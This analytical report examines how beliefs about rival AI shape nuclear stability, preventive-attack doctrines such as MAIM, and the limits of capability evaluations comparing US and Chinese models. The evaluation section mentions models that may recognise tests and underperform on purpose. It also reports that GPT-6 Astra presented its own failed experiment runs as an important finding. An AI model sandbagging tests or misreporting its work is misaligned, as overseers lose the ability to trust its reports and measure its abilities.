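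In a 2025 paper, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, and Sarah Myers West argued that talk of an arms race encourages governments to accept lower safety standards for AI than for other dangerous technologies, such as nuclear power. This could lead to unreliable military systems that make the country less secure. A state could harm itself by rushing in this way even if it judged China's AI correctly.

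The term "arms race" may not fit competition in AI. Paul Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, rejected it in 2021. Under the definition he used, countries are in an arms race when their rivalry makes them increase military spending or forces unusually fast. AI accounted for less than 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget at the time. Scharre still worried that militaries would cut back on testing to field AI first.

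Spending on AI has since grown enormously, but most of it is commercial. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. Military spending has grown too, and the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for 2026. This growth would count as part of an arms race by Scharre's definition only if competition with China caused it. The success of drones in Ukraine would have been a reason to buy more of them anyway.

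### What have these beliefs changed?

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Officials said China could use the chips for surveillance and for modern weapons, including nuclear ones. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are mainly about AI, because advanced models need so much computing power. Neither explanation requires that anyone thought China was ahead. ChatGPT did not yet exist, and American dominance seemed secure. Beliefs about how important AI would become explain the controls better than an overestimate of Chinese models does.

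An overestimate of Huawei may later have helped loosen the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Supporters argued that Huawei already offered comparable systems, so refusing would mainly help Huawei. But that argument also depends on how many systems China can make, and the think tank CFR estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Nvidia also lobbied for the sale, and Trump wanted better trade relations, so it is hard to know how much the belief about Huawei mattered.

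The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race and calls for deploying new commercial models within 30 days of their release. It also says the United States is ahead and should build on its lead. Fear of China may have made the Pentagon more impatient, but commercial models had improved so much that it would have had reason to hurry even without a rival.

The causes of Chinese government programs are also hard to separate. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from the Google company DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. China published a national AI plan less than two months later, and the Hudson Institute says the defeat galvanized the government. But officials are unlikely to have written the plan in eight weeks. AlphaGo had already beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, which left more time for a response.

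China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts and test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Silos and submarine-launched missiles would both help its nuclear forces survive the kind of AI-assisted attack that its researchers describe. But China was already building the silos by 2021, and it had older reasons to protect its missiles, including American missile defenses and the much larger American arsenal. Fear of American AI may be a reason to continue the buildup, but it is a poor explanation for why it began.

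## Could an overestimate of AI lead to nuclear instability or a preventive attack?

The Chinese military researchers who worry that American AI will find their country's missiles may be overestimating it, but their fear could be dangerous even if it is wrong. Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that a system for tracking and targeting nuclear launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing." A state that expects to lose its second-strike force in a surprise attack has a reason to build more weapons, or to fire its existing ones sooner.

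Geist and Lohn thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that worked, because it would leave both sides unsure what would happen in a war. They also saw that a state might still want such a system, even if it never intended to attack, because a rival that believes its missiles are vulnerable may back down in a crisis.

### What the experts disagreed about

The argument came out of three workshops that the RAND Corporation held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Nuclear specialists, AI researchers and officials were among those who took part, and the groups tried to look ahead to 2040. Participants generally agreed that advanced AI could make nuclear war more likely, but did not agree on how.

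Some participants, whom Geist and Lohn call "Complacents," thought that even advanced AI would fail to find hidden launchers, because it would have too little data and could not tell launchers from decoys. "Alarmists" thought that an algorithm that barely worked could frighten a rival into attacking first or expanding its arsenal. "Subversionists" expected states to find ways to fool each other's AI. Such methods could reassure a state that was confident of hiding its launchers, but also tempt an attacker that thought it could fool the other side's warning system.

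At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track a rival's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on programs that learn to generate realistic fakes, thought that states could use such fakes to mislead the tracking systems. In this case, the group with more knowledge of AI was more skeptical of what it could do. Geist and Lohn suspected that the workshops had too few Complacents, because the AI researchers who attended were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues.

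### Hitting a launcher before it moves

Russia and China put some of their long-range missiles on vehicles so that an attacker will not know where to aim. To destroy a launcher, the attacker needs sensors that work at night and through clouds, and enough of them to keep watch over the areas where launchers patrol. It must tell the launcher apart from other vehicles and decoys, send the position to a weapon, and hit the launcher before it drives away. To disarm its rival, it must do this to every launcher at about the same time, while also destroying the rival's silos and submarines.

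AI helps most with analyzing data. It can search images continuously, combine them with signals from other sensors, and guide drones that follow launchers, but it cannot by itself put more satellites overhead or make a warhead arrive sooner.

The longer a warhead takes to arrive, the more ground the attacker has to cover. A truck traveling at 60 kilometers an hour could be up to 10 kilometers away after ten minutes, but only 2 kilometers away after two. If it could drive in any direction, the area to cover would be 25 times as large after ten minutes as after two. In an earlier RAND model, which Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker firing from ten minutes away would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton ones to be confident of destroying one launcher. At that rate, destroying 100 launchers would take 300 to 500 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States has deployed.

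An attacker firing accurate cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two nuclear warheads to destroy each launcher. From a few minutes away, even conventional weapons might be enough. But the attacker would first have to move these weapons close to its rival's launchers. The rival might see them arrive, conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them, and start a war that neither side wanted.

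The rival could also interfere with the search. Participants in the third workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. A state that depends on this defense might have to strike satellites early in a crisis, which its opponent could easily mistake for the start of a larger attack.

In the late 1980s, an American project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use AI for this purpose. Its expert systems were supposed to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles, but the AI of the time was not good enough.

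In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Michael Horowitz still sees large obstacles to destroying mobile launchers. He points out that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough, because it will have moved by the time a weapon arrives. So much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. But he warns that the danger would grow if AI, batteries, communications and weapons improved faster than most experts assume.

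Experts have underestimated AI before. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself. OpenAI's models had already made mathematical discoveries by 2026. This progress is a reason to distrust long forecasts for the parts of the problem that depend mainly on software, though it does not change physical limits such as how often a satellite passes overhead.

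### Looking for submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of most second-strike forces to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate. The science of finding submarines would then already be 50 years beyond the level otherwise expected when that submarine retires.

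Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and the result depends entirely on the assumed tenfold speedup. However fast the research, submarines may not give off a signal that can be detected from far away. The same AI could also help engineers design quieter submarines and better decoys. The scenario is most worrying if only one country has the faster research, and even then that country's navy would have to put the results to use. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

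Horowitz gives practical reasons to doubt that the oceans will become transparent. Underwater drones have little room for batteries and equipment, must stay quiet to avoid detection, and cannot easily send messages through seawater. Some submarines have to pass through known chokepoints, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, but even these would need so many sensors that watching them would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

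In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is more confident that an attacker could solve these problems. Pimpale, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, proposes combining several methods. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary submarine at depths of up to 200 meters, but only in clear weather. Both methods give only occasional glimpses, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarine once it was found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar constellation in 2028.

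Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented a disarming strike. He thinks that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The defender can't afford to keep up, because the other side can always build another missile. If AI reduced the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defense would become affordable. The country with better AI could then attack first and shoot down the few missiles that survived.

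He supports the estimate with the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent. Production and launches account for the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds or more.

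Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of a component's price also reflects mental work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But a government that bought tens of thousands of interceptors would already spread the cost of design and testing over many units, so cheaper research would save less on each one.

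His argument also requires the rival to stay far behind. A country that got equally good AI a few months later could use it to make cheaper missiles and decoys. China's models are close to American ones, so an American advantage of this kind would have to come mainly from more computing power.

A reader's comment below the article argues that states could react long before anyone built the satellites or interceptors, and Pimpale also expects beliefs about AI to affect policy that early. James Fearon, a scholar of bargaining and war, raises a technical objection. He wrote a chapter on AI and nuclear weapons for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) summarizes his view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, and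 that even an AI far more capable than people would struggle to overcome them.

The skeptics have the better case for the forces that exist in 2026, because an attacker would have to overcome every obstacle at once. Their case is weaker for the late 2030s, when navies will still be using submarines they are ordering now, and for countries with few launchers. A system that could find most of North Korea's missiles might be useless against Russia, but Russian planners could still fear how it would improve.

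### More warheads and less time

A state that loses confidence in its second-strike force can build a larger one. A state that wants 50 warheads to survive a surprise attack needs 100 if it believes its rival could destroy half of its arsenal, 500 if it believes the rival could destroy 90 percent, and 1,000 at 95 percent. Small overestimates therefore matter most when the state already believes its rival could destroy nearly all of its arsenal.

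A lagging state may not regain its confidence by expanding its nuclear arsenal. Pimpale points out that if AI makes the attacker's weapons cheap, the lagging state may pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to threaten that silo. A larger arsenal can also worsen the security dilemma.

A cheaper response is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the incoming warheads land. Missiles launched in time escape destruction in their silos, but leaders have only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. According to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes.

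Geist and Lohn think Russia has already moved in this direction. Around 2000, Moscow expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. Russian leaders then began to worry that the United States would learn to find the mobile missiles, and they started developing Sarmat, another large silo-based missile. An enemy knows where silos are, so Russia would have to launch Sarmat during an attack or defend the silo against incoming warheads. A missile with many warheads also looks suited to a first strike. Fear of American surveillance is a plausible reason for the change, but Russia also wanted missiles that could carry enough warheads to get past American defenses.

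In 1983, a Soviet system's false report of American missiles showed the danger of relying on warnings. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. If he had trusted it, Soviet leaders might have had to decide within minutes whether to retaliate.

A state that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack can also authorize commanders in advance to launch. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to do this. Accounts differ, but most say it would check for signs of a nuclear attack, try to contact the general staff, and pass launch authority to local commanders if nobody answered. This would make retaliation more certain if leaders died, but it could also let commanders launch if a technical failure cut off leaders who were still alive.

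AI could also reduce some of these dangers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists more reliable warning among AI's possible benefits and new paths to escalation among its risks. Software that recognized a false alarm or detected a real launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, but this would help only if they used the time to check the warning instead of planning a faster response.

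### Why confidence matters

Horowitz argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike forces are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects enough of its weapons to survive an attack has little reason to let software speed up a launch, but one that expects to lose them may prefer a fast, unreliable system to none. Overestimating a rival's AI could make a state doubt that its weapons would survive, and so lead it to rely too much on its own AI.

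He adds that people tend to expect too much of a new technology at first. During this period they are especially prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgment. In 2003, for example, American crews trusted the Patriot air defense system when it misidentified friendly aircraft, and shot them down. Later, accidents or disappointment may make people trust the technology too little, until experience brings their expectations closer to its real performance. Participants in the RAND workshops likewise thought the greatest danger would come just after AI made something new possible.

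American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in core nuclear tasks, which fits Horowitz's argument. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear forces, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia, by contrast, has developed the nuclear torpedo Status-6, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed bombers. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might also be tempted to automate.

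This evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. Russia's interest in automation could come from the weakness of its conventional forces, and authoritarian leaders may like automation because they distrust their own officers. China is a difficult case for the argument because it has less reason than the United States to be confident in its second-strike force, yet it too has said that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. That is easy to say, though, so China's preparations would be better evidence of what it would do in a crisis.

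Horowitz also gives reasons to expect every nuclear power to be cautious. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders want to decide for themselves when to use nuclear weapons. A frightened government would have to overcome both preferences before it let AI make that decision.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and nuclear deterrence, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear weapons limit what a country can gain from better AI. Even a country with far better technology has to restrain itself as long as its rivals can retaliate. If AI took away their ability to retaliate, the country that had it could threaten and dominate them. A government that expects this from a rival has a reason to attack the rival's AI program before the program can threaten the government's nuclear weapons.

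In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a strategy on the possibility of a preventive attack. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others by building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could escalate from covert operations to open cyberattacks and then to missile strikes on data centers. If every state expects this response, none should try to race ahead.

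In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and nobody can mistake a nuclear explosion for ordinary research. Under MAIM, a state attacks preventively, before its rival has done any harm, because of what the rival's AI might later make possible. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* lists a clear red line among the things that make nuclear deterrence work. It is much harder to say when a training run becomes a bid for domination.

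A state considering sabotage therefore has to judge how capable the rival's AI is, how fast it is improving, and whether an attack would stop it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that such proposals assume states can recognize dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Satellites can show buildings and cooling equipment but not an improved training method.

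### What a false alarm could do

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced AI in a particular data center, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat credible, the state considers firing missiles at the site, which could start a nuclear war. Such a mistake is plausible because one zone of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia looks much like the others from above but probably holds no powerful AI chips.

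The attacker in such a case would have bombed a nuclear-armed country to stop a project that was somewhere else or did not exist. Even if the victim did not retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to build its next data center in secret. The attacker would then have less evidence about the victim's AI, and might take the lack of evidence as proof of concealment, as American officials did with Iraq.

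Less violent sabotage can also lead to mistaken retaliation, because training runs sometimes fail for ordinary reasons and a government that expected sabotage might blame a rival. As in the earlier calculation of when a preventive attack is worthwhile, exaggerating the danger and wrongly expecting an easy success would both push a state toward acting.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have further doubts about MAIM. AI may help companies find and fix weaknesses in their own computers, so covert sabotage and cyberattacks could stop working. States could then threaten only missile strikes. Better algorithms and chips may also let developers build dangerous AI without huge data centers, so MAIM could delay superintelligence but not prevent it. And MAIM would deter a government only if that government already expected its rivals to attack.

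They do not reject deterrence outright. It could slow an AI race and give researchers time to make AI safer. The race could also lead to nuclear war, and they cannot say which danger is greater.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics by arguing that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project in any case, and that suitable precautions could make this impulse less dangerous. This is a good answer to those who think Hendrycks and colleagues invented the threat. It does less to solve the problem of false alarms, because a state that is going to act anyway can still choose the wrong target.

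*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a reason to expect Chinese beliefs about American superintelligence to stay fairly close to the truth. China has strong intelligence services, and American AI projects probably cannot keep their technical progress secret from them. But the paper also notes that many influential people in China doubt that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could underestimate the United States and react too late.

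Other strategists would rather make countries harder to harm than threaten to attack AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence. This approach may fail if the breakthrough really gives one state an overwhelming advantage.

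### Would a state really attack?

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at most mental tasks, could tempt states into war. They set out the conditions that make preventive attacks more likely and apply them to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summed up the answer in a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI."

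Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would attack. Superintelligence does not yet exist, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's program, and bombing would be extremely risky because the United States and China, the leading AI powers, both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country starting a war over research that looked harmless.

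But they don't think that fear of nuclear war would always prevent an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. An attack would be more likely if a rival seemed to be having an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI. A state might then think this was its last chance to act, although it could be very hard at the time to tell such an explosion from a run of ordinary improvements.

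Fear of a rival's AI could also make an existing dispute worse. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. In a crisis there, each side might weigh the future of AI along with the other stakes. An exaggerated belief about the other side's AI could tip the decision toward war, even if it wasn't the main cause.

Underestimates also carry risks. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. A state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its forces, and both sides might expect to win. Rendall and colleagues also warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quicker to fire in a crisis. Rendall's two co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also wrote the earlier criticism of MAIM, so the papers' agreement about the dangers of a race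 is not independent confirmation.

For an overestimate of AI to cause a preventive attack by itself, leaders would have to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that their rival is close to getting it, and that an attack would stop the rival without consequences they couldn't bear. Few governments are likely to hold all three beliefs in 2026. A state needs to believe much less before it adds warheads or puts its missiles on higher alert. Secret sabotage also requires less certainty than a missile strike, because its planners may think they can deny it if they turn out to be wrong.

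According to Import AI, the RAND findings present a dilemma for advisers. Convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful may make them more willing to attack a rival's program, but telling them nothing may leave them unprepared when such AI arrives.

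## What can capability evaluations tell a rival state?

Government advisers assessing a rival's AI can start with capability evaluations, since anyone can test a public model. But a test score alone doesn't show what the rival's military could do with the model. Suppose a Chinese analyst reads that an American model solved 90 percent of a set of hacking problems, and concludes that American forces could shut down China's power grid. The analyst has assumed that the problems resemble the real task, that the testers got the model's best performance, and that the model can carry out many steps without a mistake that makes the attack fail. The analyst has also assumed that American forces have connected the model to their own people, data and weapons, and that it would work against an opponent trying to stop it. A mistake about any of these can make the analyst overestimate or underestimate what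 American forces could do.

### What the test contains

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead in AI. The article pointed to front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), where Kimi had beaten leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests by the evaluator Arena.

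The British and American governments have their own testers, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On July 23 they published very different results in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward turning each into an attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Kimi never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

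Both results can be correct, but an analyst who saw only the coding result would overestimate Kimi as a weapon. Seeing only the hacking result would lead the analyst to underestimate its value to a software company. American models also perform unevenly across tasks. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering.

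Test designers also choose tasks for their own purposes. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design and trading, where the designers expect the best models to be most valuable. They deliberately left out government. The results may help an investment firm choose a model, but they are poor evidence of what AI can do for an army, except in cybersecurity.

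### Leaked questions and chosen results

Once test questions are public, they can end up in the training data for new models. A model may then repeat an answer from that data instead of solving the problem. Testers guard against this by keeping some questions secret. CAISI built a private test called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The table compares PortBench scores with scores on a version of SWE-bench, the public test of real software problems.

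| Model | Country | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | United States | 73% | 41% |

The Chinese models score at least 30 points lower on the private test, while GPT-5.5 scores only 3 points lower. Leaked questions could explain this, but GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also drops by 32 points. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from weak ones. Whatever the cause, anyone who looked only at SWE-bench would think these five models were nearly equal.

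Developers can also publish the results that suit them. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested the same model in April 2026 and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek could get its result without inventing anything because it chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance.

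A developer can get a similar effect by counting only the best of several attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time has an 87.5 percent chance of solving it at least once in three independent tries. That score is fair if a user can tell which attempt worked, but misleading if the user has to act on the first answer.

### How the US government tests Chinese models

CAISI's estimate of eight months combines the results of 16 tests on 35 models. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for marking exams, and treats each model as a student and each task as a question. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning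 and mathematics.

On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies a model's odds of solving any task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times higher. On a hard task that DeepSeek solves 5 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 43 percent of the time. On an easy task that DeepSeek solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6 percent of the time, so easy tests make models look alike. On three sets of high school competition problems, DeepSeek scored 96 or 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent.

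The table shows CAISI's findings on five sets of Chinese models.

| Model | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Several DeepSeek models | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Better than earlier open-weight models, but behind even GPT-5 and Opus 4 in hacking and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind |
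| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to a six-month-old American model overall and a four-month-old one in hacking |
| Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well behind the best American models |

A Chinese reader has an obvious reason to distrust these results, because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced through NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI's later reports are more careful. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and it judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also reproduced some of the developers' own scores to check that it had set up their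 models correctly.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Outsiders can't check PortBench, because publishing it would spoil it. The method also sums up a model's ability in one number, which hides how uneven models such as Kimi K3 are. CAISI had to estimate even that model's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Small differences between scores mean little, since CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 percent on ExploitBench in one report and 24 percent in another later that month.

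Results also go out of date quickly. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, released GLM-5.3 about five weeks after the date on CAISI's July report. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said it would hold back the new model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The warning also served as advertising for the model, and GLM-5.3 still trailed the best American models in hacking. But anyone still relying on CAISI's report would have underestimated Z.ai.

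### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until the testers used a prompt from Z.ai. The prompt was only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and the model's confidence in that answer.

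Computing time can matter much more. Pruet and colleagues point out that with enough computing power, a model can do many tasks that it cannot do with only a little reasoning. CAISI limits how much text a model can read and write on each task, partly to make comparisons fair. A government that cared about one target could let a model use far more, so the model's score under such a limit may be well below what that government could achieve with it.

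A score can also overstate how useful a model would be when time is short, if the model worked for a long time on each task. In simulations by OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of using a computer and took roughly 40 minutes per task. That would be fast enough for many office jobs but not for a crew with two minutes to respond to a missile.

Safeguards, which make a model refuse dangerous requests, create a similar problem. CAISI measured the hacking skills of American models with some of their safeguards switched off, so its scores are closer to what the US government could get from these models than to what an ordinary customer could. A Chinese analyst who tested only the public versions might mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. The analyst would also miss models that companies have not released to the public, such as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. That model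 scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, when its best public rival scored 41 percent.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in normal use. For example, it could do badly on purpose if its training had taught it that showing a dangerous skill leads to restrictions. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always include what affects the answer. A state that wanted to hide its strength could train a model to fail certain kinds of questions. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect." The committee was worried mainly about security, but ordinary evaluations may also miss hidden skills.

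The results of even an honest test of behavior can depend on a few words in the prompt. Several studies found that language models often escalated to nuclear war when researchers asked them to handle international crises. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter describes a later study in which telling the models to "be cautious" greatly reduced escalation. A rival that knew only the earlier studies might overestimate how reckless an American military system is.

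### Twenty steps in a row

Military operations usually take many steps, so even a small chance of failure at each one can make the whole operation likely to fail. Suppose an operation has 20 steps, a model succeeds at each of them 90 percent of the time, and any mistake ends the operation. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12 percent. A model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time would finish about 82 percent of the time.

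Suppose an operation has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model scores 90 percent on individual steps. An analyst who expects the operation to work nine times out of ten will overestimate the model, which would finish only about 12 percent of the time if the steps are independent. The same analyst may then underestimate the next model, because an improvement from 90 to 99 percent looks modest on a chart but raises the chance of finishing to about 82 percent, almost seven times as high.

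The result depends heavily on what happens after a mistake.

| What happens after a mistake | 90% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| The operation fails | 12% | 82% |
| The model notices and retries that step once | 82% | 99.8% |
| The operation fails, but the attacker can start again up to nine times | 73% | Nearly 100% |
| All the mistakes fall in the same operations | 90% | 99% |

In the second row, a model that notices all its mistakes and can retry each step once does as well as a model that succeeds 99 percent of the time without retrying. The third row matters for hacking because an attacker can send many AI agents against many targets and needs only some of them to succeed. The last row no longer assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the model fails at every step on one unusual kind of network and all other networks are easy, it will finish the operation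 on every ordinary network.

An opponent can make all these numbers worse. The first mistake may set off an alarm, after which the defenders block further attempts and make every later step harder, so retrying would do little good. A missile crew or a drone in combat may not get a second attempt.

UK AISI tests models on individual hacking skills and on whole simulated attacks, and the simulations are better evidence of whether a model can combine the skills. One simulation, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten. The best American models finished six or seven in ten.

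If every step were equally hard and any mistake ended the attempt, a model that finished one attempt in ten would have about a 93 percent chance of completing each step, and a model that finished seven in ten would have about a 99 percent chance. A difference of six percentage points per step could therefore separate a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds. Kimi completed 17 steps on average, which fits a rate closer to 96 percent. The later steps may be harder, but ten attempts are too few to tell.

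UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They also explained that the test is easier than a real attack because the network has no defenders or security software, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the designers made sure that a route to the goal exists. An attacker might have several of these advantages against a small hospital but would have none against a Chinese military network.

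### From tests to jobs

Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and staff graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary tests. An analyst who had seen only the index would have missed this 17-point difference.

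*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an account of an earlier round, shows why 65 percent is still a failure. The percentage is the share of requirements that a model's work met, and a manager would have sent back the work on every task. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An intelligence officer could easily miss a mistake like this because the report would look finished.

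The test can also make models look worse than they are. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models have mastered will keep showing failure, however good the models become. Work that needs correction can also still save time. In the November test, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. Governments need this kind of analysis to learn how much computing power a rival has.

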